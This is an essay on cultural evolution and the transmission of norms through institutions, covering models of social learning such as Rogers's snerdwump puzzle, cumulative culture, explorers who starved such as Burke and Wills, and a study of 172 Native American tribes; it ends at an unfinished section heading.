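# Human Culture, Instinct and the Institutions That Pass Norms Between Generations

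## What is meant by instinct, culture, norm and institution

Human culture is the information that people acquire from one another rather than inherit in their genes or work out alone. It includes languages, recipes, tools, beliefs and rules of conduct. The field of cultural evolution studies how this information spreads and changes, drawing on biology, anthropology, psychology and economics. A related literature in economics and philosophy studies institutions, which are lasting arrangements, such as marriage, property and courts, that carry rules from one generation to the next. How well they do this matters to anyone who founds an institution and wants it to keep its purpose. Some writers now ask how well institutions that might govern advanced artificial intelligence would do it.

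### One kind of food, six terms

What people eat, and what they refuse to eat, is enough to tell the main terms apart.

An *instinct* is a behaviour, or a tendency to behave, that develops reliably in individuals who have neither learned it from others nor found it by trial and error. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James included sucking, which is almost perfect at birth, and the faces infants make at bitter and sweet tastes in his list of their instinctive acts. Other instincts develop later. James quotes an experiment by a naturalist named Spalding, who shut five unfledged swallows in a box too small for them to stretch their wings and hung it near the nest so that the parents could feed them. One died. Spalding released the other four once they had their feathers. Two wavered in the air, and the other two flew no differently, as far as he could see,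 from old birds. It is much harder to test people this way, by preventing them from learning a behaviour and seeing whether it appears anyway.

*Culture* is information that affects behaviour and that people learn *socially*, meaning from other people. A woman learns socially if she avoids a reef fish because her aunt warned her about it, or because she noticed that other women leave it in the pot. If she avoids it because she once ate it and fell ill, she has learned *individually*, which people do through their own observation, reasoning or trial and error. The entry on cultural evolution in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) includes attitudes, skills and institutional rules in culture, along with knowledge and belief.

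Culture does not have to be true or useful to meet the definition, which covers both helpful and harmful food taboos. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites research in Fiji in which food taboos cut women's chance of fish poisoning during pregnancy by 30 per cent. It also cites many studies from Asia and Africa in which taboos kept pregnant women from nourishing food.

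Some culture is know-how, and some is rules about what people ought to do. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children*, a study of fishing households in Komodo District in eastern Indonesia, describes a rule against breastfeeding women eating parrotfish, rabbitfish, sea urchins or shellfish, which people there believe upset the baby's stomach. Mothers passed the taboo on to later mothers. A woman who ate the forbidden fish was "disobeying her mother", although people granted that the choice was hers. That mild disapproval makes the taboo a *norm*, a shared rule about what people ought or ought not to do, whose breach invites disapproval or punishment. A way of smoking fish is also culture, but it is not a norm, because a cook who does it differently breaks no such rule.

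The philosopher Hindriks (2021) proposes in *Institutions and their strength* that a norm exists when a substantial number of people expect others to believe that one ought to follow the rule. A norm can therefore exist even if few people believe in the rule themselves. A mother in Komodo might privately think parrotfish harmless and still know what she is supposed to do. Hindriks allows for the extreme case in which everybody follows a rule because each person wrongly thinks the others accept it.

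An *institution* is a lasting set of connected norms and roles that organises a recurring activity. A single taboo on one fish hardly qualifies. *Food taboos*, a survey of such rules and their purposes, describes communities in Papua New Guinea where a menstruating woman may not eat fresh meat and must move out of the communal longhouse. People fear that if she eats an animal caught in a trap, the trap will fail in future, and that if she eats one caught by a dog, the dog will lose its nose. These rules about eating, housing and hunting support one another and give women and hunters different roles, so together they are much closer to an institution. The survey also describes how some sections of society tend to use food rules to reserve certain foods for themselves, which shows that an institution can serve some of its members at the expense of others.

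Instinct, culture, norm and institution are different kinds of influence, and a single meal may involve all of them. James classed some imitation as an instinct in its own right. Whether the ability to learn from others is inborn remains in dispute.

### How culture can evolve

The claim that culture evolves is fairly specific. In *Cultural Evolution*, Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015) name three conditions that any process of evolutionary adaptation must meet: individuals must vary; the variation must be heritable, meaning that information passes from some individuals to others; and some variants must be more likely than others to survive and spread.

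In one example, a young hunter wants to know how long to make his arrows. He picks out the three hunters who bring home the most game, measures their arrows and takes the average. If those arrows are 74, 78 and 82 centimetres long, while other hunters use lengths of up to a metre, he makes his 78 centimetres long. This process involves variation, because hunters used different lengths, inheritance, because he took his length from older hunters, and differential success, because no one copied the longest arrows. If everyone learns this way and one length is best, then under many conditions arrows converge on it over the generations, even if no one understands aerodynamics. Variation persists because people copy imperfectly and luck in hunting fluctuates.

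No arrow in the example is an exact copy of another. This matters because critics have objected that evolution needs discrete units that replicate faithfully, as genes do, and that ideas are not such units. Chudek and colleagues reply that averaging satisfies all three conditions without replication. According to the OECS, there is still a related dispute over how far learners preserve what they receive and how far they rebuild it in ways the human mind favours.

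"Success" here means spreading. The arrows spread by being copied. A trait can also spread by helping a group survive. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder gives the example of communities with generous food-sharing norms, which may hold together better and lose fewer members, so that the norms become more common. But a trait can also spread because it is easy to copy or hard to give up, regardless of how it affects the people who hold it.

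One of the differences between cultural and genetic evolution that matter most for norms is that people can acquire cultural traits from people other than their parents. Transmission is *vertical* when children learn from their parents, *oblique* when they learn from other adults of their parents' generation, and *horizontal* when people learn from others of their own generation. The Komodo taboo spreads mostly vertically, and playground slang spreads horizontally. A teacher without children can pass cultural traits to hundreds of people, and a new habit can spread through a population within a few years, which no human gene can do.

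Learners can also deliberately change what they receive before passing it on. Vallinder calls this guided variation, in contrast to the random variation from copying errors. Suppose every hunter who inherits a 78-centimetre arrow finds by practice that a slightly shorter one flies better, and trims it to 76. The next generation starts from 76 even though nobody chose between rival models. Genetic mutation has no such tendency to move in a useful direction. Guided variation can therefore speed up adaptation, but it also lets each generation change what it inherits for reasons that earlier generations may not have shared.

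*Cumulative culture* is the outcome when improvements build up over generations until no individual could have invented the result alone. Chudek and colleagues treat it as the threshold a species must cross to count as cultural.

### Institutions as rules and as equilibria

Scholars agree on most examples of institutions but disagree about what the examples have in common. The best-known answer comes from the economist Douglass North, who called institutions the rules of the game in a society. These rules include written constitutions and laws and unwritten codes of conduct. On this account, marriage is a body of rules about who may marry whom, how often, and what spouses owe each other and their children.

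The rival account treats institutions as *equilibria*, patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own actions. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, point out that Americans drive on the right because they expect other drivers to do so and want to avoid a crash. The practice is stable because no driver gains by switching sides alone. A legislature could decree that women drive on the right and men on the left, but the decree would not motivate anyone to obey it.

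In *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, Hindriks and Guala (2014) use a small game about land to show what each account leaves out. Two farmers want the same field, and each must decide whether to use it or keep off. In each cell, the first number is the first farmer's payoff and the second is the other's.

| | Second farmer uses the field | Second farmer keeps off |
|---|---|---|
| **First farmer uses the field** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
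| **First farmer keeps off** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the other farmer uses the field, keeping off is better (1 against 0, since two users end up fighting). If the other keeps off, using it is better (2 against 1). So there are two stable outcomes in which each farmer makes a definite choice, and in both, one farmer uses the field and the other keeps off. The payoffs don't determine which farmer uses it. If each tosses a coin to decide, both average 1. If they instead adopt the rule that whoever arrived first may use the field, neither gains by breaking it as long as the other follows it, and if each is first half the time, both average 1.5. The incentives keep the rule in force, but the farmers needed the rule to settle who uses the field. Hindriks and Guala conclude that institutions are rules in equilibrium, meaning rules that people have reason to follow given that others follow them.

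A community can change incentives that are wrong to begin with. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (Currie, Campenni and colleagues, 2021) describes Nepalese villages that share irrigation water. When someone breaks the rules about water or maintenance, the village shuts one of his cows in a pen in the middle of the settlement. Everyone knows whose cow it is, and the neighbours may milk it until he pays a fine.

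The two accounts disagree about whether a written rule that nobody follows is an institution. Hindriks and Guala's example is a French ban on women wearing trousers, which they describe as a law of 1799. The historian Bard (2013) corrects the details in *Le droit au pantalon*. The ban was an ordinance of the Paris police, dated 7 November 1800, that required any woman who wished to dress as a man to obtain a permit based on a medical certificate. By the late twentieth century, women in Paris wore trousers and the police did not stop them, but the ordinance had never been repealed. It was still an institution if institutions are formal rules, but not if they are equilibria, because the stable pattern was for women to wear trousers freely.

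Some defenders of the rules account would reject the first half of that. The economist Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, follows Elinor Ostrom in requiring that rules be in actual or potential use in a community, so he too would exclude a true dead letter. He also objects to defining institutions by behaviour. A firm whose workers are all on holiday produces nothing, but it still exists and keeps its capacity to produce.

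The French case shows why "potential use" matters, since a written rule can outlast the behaviour it once governed and still be invoked. People already thought the ordinance dead in 1930, when the athlete Violette Morris went to court over her right to wear trousers, but Bard recounts how it served as one more argument for excluding her from women's sport. In 1969 the Paris prefect of police declined to repeal it, arguing that fashion might make such texts relevant again. Forty years later he told Bard that he had found skirts more becoming.

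Both accounts are useful for questions about transmission, and Currie and colleagues combine them in evolutionary terms. People vary, learn and inherit rules, but whether a given rule takes hold depends on the surrounding equilibrium, including the other institutions already in place. Currie and colleagues reserve "institution" for the rules and call a particular university or bank an organisation, whereas Hodgson counts organisations as institutions because none can function without rules of membership and authority. Hodgson's wider usage is convenient when discussing a court or a regulator, whose rules and staff are hard to discuss separately.

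### From instinct theory to cultural evolution

James disputed the common remark that humans differ from other animals by having almost no instincts. He thought that humans had more impulses than any other animal, and that their conduct looks flexible because their contrary instincts are "so many that they block each other's path". William McDougall built a social psychology on a similar view in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), where he argued that inborn tendencies drive all thought and action, individual or collective. *McDougall's Social Psychology*, a review by the philosopher George Herbert Mead, quotes his definition of an instinct as an inherited disposition to notice objects of a certain class, to feel a particular emotion on perceiving them, and to act, or want to act, in a particular way. McDougall's book reached a 23rd edition in 1936, and a retrospective by Richards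 (2008) calls it the most successful psychology book by a British author. It also provoked a reaction, although McDougall later wrote that he had supposed he was only making a generally held view more precise. In *Instinct* (1924), the sociologist Luther Lee Bernard complained that hardly any concept in the social sciences had so uncertain a meaning. His complaint was fair, because a term that covers both a baby's grimace and the motives of nations cannot settle much about either.

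Darwin argued in 1871 that languages evolve, with selection favouring some words and grammatical forms over others, and several disciplines went on to apply evolutionary thinking to culture. Social scientists largely dropped this approach in the early twentieth century, according to the OECS because it was associated with eugenics and because evolution was mistakenly believed to mean progress through fixed stages. The modern field dates from two books of mathematical models. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) worked out how traits spread by vertical, oblique and horizontal transmission. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985) asked when natural selection would favour social learning over individual exploration or genetic adaptation, and what psychology it would then produce. Chudek and colleagues count 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's book, about half of which treat cultural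 traits as varying continuously, like the length of an arrow. This work changed the old debate between instinct and culture by making the capacity for culture something to be explained by natural selection.

### The claims to be tested

The case for taking the transmission of norms seriously rests on four linked claims, each of which could be wrong or only partly right.

1. *Humans depend on learned culture.* The claim is that people survive and cooperate largely by means of what they learn from others, and rely on it more than on instinct. It would be in trouble if people without the local culture managed about as well by their wits, or if the behaviour that matters most developed without lessons.

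2. *Institutions help to carry that culture.* They create roles, such as teacher, judge or elder, which new people fill when the old ones die. Families and friends also pass norms on, however, so it has to be shown that institutions add something.

3. *What people learn can be lost or changed.* A skill that nobody practises or records disappears with the last person who had it, and learners may alter a norm by accident or by design. How often this happens, and how fast, is a matter of evidence.

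4. *So the stability of an institution depends on how people transmit it.* This does not follow automatically, even if the rest is true. Drivers keep to the right chiefly because collisions hurt, and the practice would probably survive a good deal of bad teaching. But a newcomer must still find out which side is the right one, and few institutions punish a mistake so promptly.

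## When natural selection favours copying over instinct

It is not obvious why natural selection would produce a species that depends on learned culture. An instinct needs no teacher and does not disappear with the last person who practised it. Individual learning gives up-to-date information, while copied information is second-hand and may be outdated or may have been wrong from the start. In Boyd and Richerson's theory, whether natural selection favours copying despite these drawbacks depends largely on how fast the environment changes.

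### A climate that is either wet or dry

In a place where the climate is either wet or dry, one way of getting food might work when it is wet and another when it is dry.

Instinct does best if the climate switches once in several thousand generations. Individuals born with the right habit leave more offspring, so their genes spread long before the next switch. McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012) point out in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning* that genes work well in a perfectly stationary environment, without the mental equipment that learning needs or the mistakes that learners make.

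If the climate has an even chance of switching between one generation and the next, genes cannot adapt fast enough, and copying parents does not help because their habits are right only half the time, so everyone has to learn for themselves which behaviour suits the current climate.

Suppose the climate switches about once in twenty generations. That is probably too often for selection to rebuild an instinct each time, but what the last generation did is still right about nineteen times in twenty. Copying is then almost as accurate as individual learning and avoids its dangers. A rat that eats only what its elders eat misses foods they never tried, but it is less likely to be poisoned than a rat that samples every new food.

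Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler (2025), in *Memory, innovation and vertical learning*, report the same three-part pattern from earlier models, but many of those models assume that an individual remembers only one behaviour at a time. In their own simulations, each of 200 individuals can store up to 500 behaviours and forget some of them, while the environment switches between two states, such as wet and dry. In some runs children inherit everything their parent knows, and in others they start with nothing. Inheritance helped most when the environment changed at an intermediate rate, and it helped more when new solutions were hard to find. Families could preserve knowledge of the wet state through a dry period that outlasted everyone who had seen rain, so a tradition that is currently useless can still be worth keeping if the old conditions return.

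People also meet new environments by moving. Newcomers can copy residents who already know what works, but when the climate changes for everyone at once, their neighbours don't know what works either. Copying should therefore be more useful after a move than after a general change. Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020), in *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, tested this on 200 people in Leipzig. Participants played a farming game in groups of four, choosing one of four crops in each of 100 rounds. Every five rounds, two players swapped regions and had to discover which crop did best in the new one. At three points in the game, the best crop could also change in both regions at once. As predicted, players relied more on other people's choices after moving than after a general change. This is evidence that people today adjust their copying to circumstances,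 at least in a game with small stakes, but it cannot show how they came to do so.

### Rogers's puzzle

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988) that copying can spread without benefiting the species, contrary to what the argument so far suggests. He invented a species called the snerdwump, in which some individuals always learn for themselves and others always copy. The version below follows McElreath and Henrich's *Modeling Cultural Evolution* (2006) and differs from Rogers's original in details that do not affect the main result.

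In each generation, one behaviour is right and brings a benefit *b*, while all others bring none. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but searching for it reduces their net benefit to *b* − *c*. Copiers avoid this loss by adopting the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. They are right with probability *q*, so their average benefit is *bq*. Between generations, the environment changes with probability *u* to a new state in which none of the old behaviours is right.

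The value of *q* depends on whom the copiers copy. Let *p* be the share of copiers in the population. With probability 1 − *p* the person copied was an individual learner, who was certainly right at the time. With probability *p* it was another copier, who was right with probability *q*. In either case the behaviour is still right only if the environment has not changed since, which has probability 1 − *u*. In the long run, then,

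*q* = (1 − *u*)[(1 − *p*) + *pq*],

and solving for *q* gives

*q* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*) / [1 − (1 − *u*)*p*].

Now let *b* = 10, *c* = 4 and *u* = 0.1. Individual learners always get 6. The table shows what everyone else gets as copiers become more common.

| Share of copiers (*p*) | Chance that a copier is right (*q*) | Average payoff to a copier | Average payoff in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
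| 0 (the first copier) | 0.90 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.83 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The first copier does very well, because everyone around it has just checked the environment. Copiers therefore leave more offspring than individual learners, and their share grows. More of them then copy other copiers, and the information they pass around gets older. Up to a point the population still gains, since fewer of its members spend effort on the search. When half are copiers, the average payoff is about 7.1, but a copier still gets 8.2 and an individual learner only 6. Copiers therefore keep spreading until the two do equally well, at *q* = 0.6 and *p* of about 0.83. If copiers became more common than that, they would do worse than learners and their share would shrink.

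At this resting point the average payoff is 6, exactly what it was before anyone copied.

Slower environmental change does not alter this. The two types do equally well when *bq* = *b* − *c*, so *q* must equal 1 − *c*/*b*, which does not depend on *u*. If *u* falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the share of copiers rises to about 97 per cent, but copiers are still right only 60 per cent of the time. Greater stability allows more copiers per learner, which cancels the whole gain. If the environment changes fast enough, copying cannot spread. In this example, when *u* is 0.4 or more, even the first copier does no better than a learner.

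In Rogers's snerdwump model, copying spreads because it is easy, but a population that copies is no better off than one that does not. This is a puzzle for anyone who thinks people spread over the globe because they could easily learn from one another. Rogers did not doubt that human culture helps people survive. He disputed a common argument that culture must be beneficial on average because selection would otherwise have removed the capacity for it. In the model, selection builds that capacity without raising the average benefit. If human culture is beneficial, something missing from the model must explain why.

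The model also implies that many people will be doing the wrong thing at any given time. McElreath and Henrich describe gullibility as an adaptation, since people would lose more by checking every received belief than they do from the errors. They suspect that even Stone Age foragers did many things that were "silly" in terms of survival and reproduction, because relying on copying produces such errors as a side effect. If they are right, the age of a tradition is weak evidence that it works.

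The errors should be most common where it is hard to find things out for oneself. Rogers suggested that the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, choose well among the foods they come across because the supply changes too fast for tradition to be a good guide, so they have to judge for themselves. He expected hunting techniques to fit local conditions less closely than food choices do, because techniques are easier to copy than to invent and go out of date slowly.

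Rogers warned, however, that his model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour. It assumes that a behaviour's value does not depend on how many others adopt it. That may hold for a way of hunting, but it clearly fails for a convention such as driving on the right, where anyone who copies the others chooses correctly. The puzzle is therefore mainly about know-how. It applies to a norm only when the norm's value depends on conditions outside the group, as with a taboo on a fish that may be poisonous.

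### Copying first and checking afterwards

Rogers listed four things his model left out. In the model, copiers do not pick successful people to copy, they do not prefer useful behaviour, nobody improves what they have copied, and nobody chooses between copying and learning for themselves according to how good the available information is.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, supplied the last of these. Their critical social learner copies first and learns individually only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. If everyone does this, the whole population ends each generation with the right behaviour. In the next generation, a copied behaviour is still right with probability 1 − *u*, and the learner gets *b*. Otherwise the learner has to find the new right behaviour individually and gets *b* − *c*. The average payoff is *b* − *uc*, which is 10 − 0.1 ×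 4 = 9.6 with the numbers above.

A lone critical learner in a population at Rogers's resting point copies the right behaviour 60 per cent of the time and gets 10, and otherwise searches and gets 6. This averages 8.4, compared with 6 for everyone else, so the strategy spreads. Once it is universal, a pure copier gets only 9 and a pure individual learner 6, so neither can return. Enquist and colleagues find that the strategy persists unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying is much more burdensome than individual learning.

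The figure of 9.6 depends on people being able to notice failure without any loss of payoff. If checking whether a copied behaviour works reduces the payoff by 1, pure copiers who skip the check can invade. The population then settles into a mixture of critical learners and pure copiers, with an average payoff of about 8.3, still well above 6. If checking reduces the payoff by 2.4 or more, the critical learner has no advantage at Rogers's resting point, and the puzzle is again unsolved.

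People can easily test some techniques for themselves, but many of the beliefs and family arrangements they take over from their elders are hard to test. An arrow that veers off course is plainly a bad one. A kayak is harder to judge, as Boyd and Richerson show in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* with the case of a young Aleut, from the islands off Alaska, who wants to know whether his father's kayak has the best possible design. He can try one or two changes and compare the few boats he sees, but this tells him very little about the frame, the joints, the skins and the season in which to take them. Boyd and Richerson ask similar questions about the causes of malaria and about whom to marry.

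Choosing whom to copy can also raise the average. In McElreath and colleagues' models, in which conditions vary from place to place, people who look at two others and copy the one who seems to be doing better always do better than people who copy at random, as long as apparent success is related to the behaviour being copied. Under some conditions they can also displace individual learners. The young hunter who measures the best hunters' arrows uses a method like this. He need not test the copied behaviour separately, but he must judge who is successful and why.

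### When copies get better

All the replies so far rest on the assumption that nobody can do better than *b*, the payoff from the right behaviour, which any individual learner could find alone. Cumulative culture removes that limit. Suppose that a person working alone could spend a lifetime designing a boat worth 10, while someone who inherits a design can raise its value by 1. After twenty generations without losses, the inherited boat is worth 30, more than anyone working alone could achieve.

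According to Boyd and Richerson, the compass improved in roughly these steps. Chinese diviners first placed polished spoons of magnetic ore on smooth surfaces. Chinese sailors later floated magnetised needles on water, then mounted the needle on a pin. Europeans acquired that version in the late Middle Ages and fixed the magnets to a card marked with 32 points, so that a helmsman could hold a precise course. Later makers learned to cancel the magnetism of the ship itself and filled the case with liquid to steady the card. A sailor who had to start with a lump of ore would have made few of these improvements.

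This answers Rogers only if the people who make improvements also inherit earlier ones. If individual learners had to start from nothing, copiers would spread until they did no better than those learners, and the gain would disappear as before. But an improver who begins with a boat worth 30 is far better off than someone who begins with driftwood. Copiers who add nothing can still benefit from the improvers' work, but the two groups can balance at a much higher level than anyone could reach alone. The improvers must also benefit enough from their own changes to make the effort worthwhile. McElreath and Henrich note that models of cumulative culture still show the same trade-off, in which people save effort on learning but sometimes end up with the wrong behaviour.

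How much this reply explains depends on how much one person can contribute. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Boyd and Richerson quote, attributes the ingenuity of cultural products to the minds that invent them. On that view, culture stores inventions but does not explain how people came up with them. Boyd and Richerson answer with the hardest case for their own view, John Harrison, who spent 37 years on a sea clock accurate enough to find longitude. His contribution was exceptional, but he built on a long tradition of clockmaking and borrowed devices from other trades. Boyd and Richerson grant that one person may well invent a simple thing, such as a knot, in a single step. The argument from cumulative culture is therefore strongest for complicated technology, and it adds little where one intelligent person could quickly find the answer.

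### Did ice-age climates favour culture?

If natural selection favours copying when the environment changes at an intermediate rate, a period of unstable climate might explain why humans came to depend on copying. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, propose that the Pleistocene, the epoch of repeated ice ages from about 2.6 million to 11,700 years ago, was such a period. They suggest that its climates became increasingly variable, both over time and from place to place, and that this favoured adaptation by culture.

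Richerson and Boyd support the proposal partly with evidence about timing. Human brains grew fairly steadily through the Pleistocene, and the brains of many other mammals grew over the longer period since the dinosaurs. They link both trends to increasingly variable environments. Brains use a great deal of energy, and a species whose brains are too large may breed too slowly to survive. Large brains must therefore have given humans some benefit that outweighed these disadvantages. Richerson and Boyd argue that this benefit was largely culture, which gave people richer food and the rules of marriage and kinship that bring mothers help.

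The shortest interval between human births is nearly half that of other apes, even though human children take longer to grow up. If culture is the reason, it has raised the average reproductive success of the species, whereas in Rogers's model copying spreads without raising it.

The other main evidence is where people lived. Members of the human genus had reached East Asia by at least 2.1 million years ago, and later humans settled the Arctic. To illustrate why this would be hard without culture, Boyd and Richerson imagine moving a troop of baboons from the wetlands of the Okavango Delta to the Namibian desert. They expect the newcomers would soon behave much like the baboons already there, because most of what a baboon needs to know is in its genes, and it can learn the rest without local teachers. The same genes would not equip them for the tundra. Nobody has done the experiment, so it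 explains the hypothesis more than it tests it.

The trends in climate and brain size may be unrelated, even though they rose together over two million years. Shared childcare, or a shift to hunting and to foods that are hard to extract, may have come first. Richerson and Boyd say only that climate "perhaps" drove the growth of the brain, and they concede that the fossil record is too poor to establish the order of events.

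A more basic difficulty is that the theory requires the climate to change at the right speed. If it changes too slowly, instincts can evolve to keep up, and if it changes too fast, people have to work things out for themselves. Supporting the theory therefore requires evidence of how often the climate changed within a few generations, or a few hundred, as well as evidence that it became more variable. Brain size can't replace that evidence. Across species, larger brains go with more individual learning as well as more social learning, so brain growth doesn't show which kind of learning made larger brains advantageous.

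Other species lived through the same climates but did not come to depend on culture in this way. Richerson and Boyd's account of the demands of large brains partly explains why. Other ape mothers get little help with their young, so they could not have raised offspring with much larger brains in any climate. But this makes childcare part of the explanation, so climate explains less. The outcome varied even within the human family. *Homo naledi*, a relative with a fairly small brain, survived until long after larger brains had evolved in other human lineages.

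It is also unclear when cumulative culture began, so any match with the climate record is hard to check. In *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, an interview about the hypothesis, Boyd observes that many sites with fossils of australopithecines, early relatives of humans, have no tools and no cut marks on bones. He suggests that small pockets of technology may have appeared, lasted for a while and then been lost, as happens in many models when learners make too many mistakes. To avoid the problem of missing fossils, researchers have compared more recent peoples to study whether stable climates make people value tradition. This question bears more directly on how long norms last than on how culture began.

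## How far humans depend on learned culture

It may never be clear when people first came to depend on culture, but researchers can study how far they depend on it now. The claim that humans rely more on learned culture than on instinct can mean three different things:

- *Differences between societies:* culture explains most of the ways in which one society differs from another.
- *Survival:* in most of the places where people live, they could not stay alive without what they have learned from others.
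- *Individual behaviour:* culture does more than instinct to determine what each person does.

Culture could explain nearly all the differences between societies and still govern only a modest part of what a person does. Sleep, for example, fills about a third of every life, but because everybody sleeps, it adds nothing to those differences. A learned skill can also take little time and still be necessary for survival. Making winter clothes may take a family a few weeks a year, but nobody survives in the Arctic without them.

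Researchers can study how societies differ by comparing many of them, and how far survival depends on learned culture by looking at travellers who ran out of supplies in places where other people live well. The dependence of individual behaviour on culture is the hardest to test, because researchers have to find out whether particular behaviours appear in people who had no chance to learn them.

### Explorers who starved where other people lived

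In August 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke led an expedition out of Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. He and three companions, William John Wills, John King and Charles Gray, went ahead from a depot at Cooper Creek and almost reached the north coast. Gray died on the way back. The other three returned to the depot on 21 April 1861, starving and exhausted, and found that the supply party had gone, leaving only a few basic rations, according to The Dig Tree's *Bush Tucker*.

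The Yandruwandha, who lived along the creek, gave the men food. One of their staples was nardoo, a clover-like fern whose hard spore cases they ground into flour. When the Yandruwandha moved on, the three men kept gathering nardoo and ate little else. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys thiamine (vitamin B1), and a lack of thiamine causes beri-beri, which damages the nerves and the heart. Wills wrote in his diary that nardoo satisfied his appetite and that, apart from the weakness, "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant". He and Burke died within about ten weeks of returning to the depot. King went looking for the Yandruwandha, who took him in and fed him until a search party arrived in September.

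The men had copied the right food but not the rest of the practice. Nardoo filled their stomachs, and they could not tell from its taste or their appetite that anything was wrong. By the time their weakness was obvious, they could hardly walk.

The usual story implies more certainty than there is about what exactly Burke and Wills failed to learn. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* says the men died of malnutrition, hastened by beri-beri, and that the Yandruwandha prepared nardoo in a way that eliminated the enzyme. The Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* is more cautious. It says the men "probably" died of beri-beri, that the local method only partly neutralised the enzyme, and that the Yandruwandha got their vitamins from a varied diet. The Dig Tree also stresses that nardoo must be eaten with protein. Nobody in 1861 knew about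 vitamins, so the diagnosis rests on the men's own descriptions and later chemical analysis of the plant.

The lesson depends on whether the preparation or the rest of the diet mattered more. If it was the preparation, the men lacked a recipe that a clever person would have been unlikely to guess. If it was the rest of the diet, they were short of fish and meat, and would have been in trouble with any single plant.

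The other famous case is Sir John Franklin's search for the Northwest Passage. His two ships left England in 1845, and in September 1846 sea ice trapped them off King William Island in Arctic Canada. Franklin died the following June. In April 1848 the remaining 105 men left the ships and set out on foot for the mainland, and all of them died.

Netsilik Inuit families lived in the same region. They wore caribou-skin clothes, built snow houses and burned seal fat in stone lamps for heat, light and drinking water. In winter they hunted seals by waiting with harpoons at the animals' breathing holes in the ice. These skills depend on one another, since a hunter without the right clothes cannot stand still on the ice for hours, and a family without seals has no fuel. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 to 1905, he learned from the Netsilik how to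 dress and travel, and none of his party of seven died there. He also had ample stores and far fewer people to feed.

Researchers still argue about how Franklin's men died. Many historians blamed scurvy. In the 1980s the anthropologist Owen Beattie and his team examined the bodies of three sailors who had died in the first winter, found high levels of lead, and suspected the solder in the expedition's food tins. A 2018 comparison of the sailors' bones gave evidence against lead as the main cause, because men who lived longer did not seem to have absorbed more of it. Researchers agree that the last survivors starved. Inuit witnesses described them to the explorer John Rae in 1854, and cut marks on the bones support their reports of cannibalism. But if illness had already weakened the crew, their ignorance of seal hunting explains less about why they died. A party of 105 was also far larger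 than a Netsilik camp, and might have needed more game than the area could supply, even with expert hunters.

Both cases are good evidence that intelligent adults, with all their instincts and a strong motive, can fail to work out in months what local people learn in childhood. But they are poor evidence about culture in general, because the explorers had a great deal of it. Nobody has observed adults without any culture, and these men had navigation, tinned meat and guns, although what they had learned was suited to other places.

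King's survival is also ambiguous evidence. He lived because the Yandruwandha fed him, which shows the value of their company as much as of their knowledge. The National Museum of Australia notes that the explorers had earlier met friendly approaches with suspicion and sometimes hostility, so Burke may have died because of how they treated people as much as because of how they prepared food.

People also remember disasters better than uneventful survivals. The sailor Alexander Selkirk lived alone on a Pacific island from 1704 to 1709, with no local people to teach him. He had a musket and a knife, the climate was mild, and earlier visitors had left goats. The explorers' deaths therefore support the claim about survival mainly for places like the Arctic and the Australian interior, where food is hard to get or dangerous to eat, though such places are still a large share of those people have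 settled.

### Environment and ancestry in 172 tribes

Cases like these cover one place at a time, so they cannot show why societies differ. *The ecological and cultural determinants*, an outline of research by the anthropologists Charles Perreault and Sarah Mathew, sets out two rival predictions. If people adapt mainly by solving problems for themselves, a society's environment should predict how its members marry, get food and inherit property. If they adapt mainly by social learning, these practices should depend on the society's history.

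The effects of environment and history are hard to separate because neighbouring peoples often share both. Suppose that ten neighbouring desert tribes all make baskets. Baskets may be the best container given the plants that grow in the desert, the tribes may all descend from one basket-making people, or one tribe may have invented baskets and the others copied it. *Neighbours and relatives*, a study of how to test such explanations, credits Francis Galton with raising the problem more than 130 years ago.

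Mathew and Perreault (2015), in *Behavioural variation in 172 small-scale societies*, tried to separate these influences. They used three sets of predictors to analyse a database of 172 Native American tribes at the time of European contact, from Canada to the south of the American West. The database records whether each tribe had each of 457 traits, in areas such as technology, settlement, kinship and ritual.

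| Set of predictors | What it measures | Number of predictors, as the critics count them |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | Local ecological conditions | 6 |
| Cultural descent | How closely a tribe's language is related to those of other tribes | 8 |
| Spatial proximity | How far the tribe lived from other tribes | 3 |

Mathew and Perreault use language as a record of ancestry, because languages split when peoples do. They call ancestry and proximity together "cultural history", since both reflect learning from other people.

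For each trait, they used logistic regression, which estimates how much each predictor raises or lowers the odds that a tribe has the trait. They ran all 131,071 possible combinations of the 17 predictors and kept the one with the best AIC score, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra predictors. They then added up the coefficients for cultural history and for ecology, ignoring plus and minus signs, and took a larger total to mean a stronger influence. Cultural history had the larger total for about 70 per cent of the traits.

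They also concluded that behaviours last for millennia. The Santa Fe Institute's *Social learning, not range of environments, best explains span of human behavior* (2015) gives the example of tribes that speak Na-Dene languages. These tribes behave more like one another than like speakers of Amerind languages, although their languages may have last shared an ancestor 15,000 years ago. This is one of the weaker comparisons because most historical linguists do not accept Amerind as a single family.

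### The dispute over the numbers

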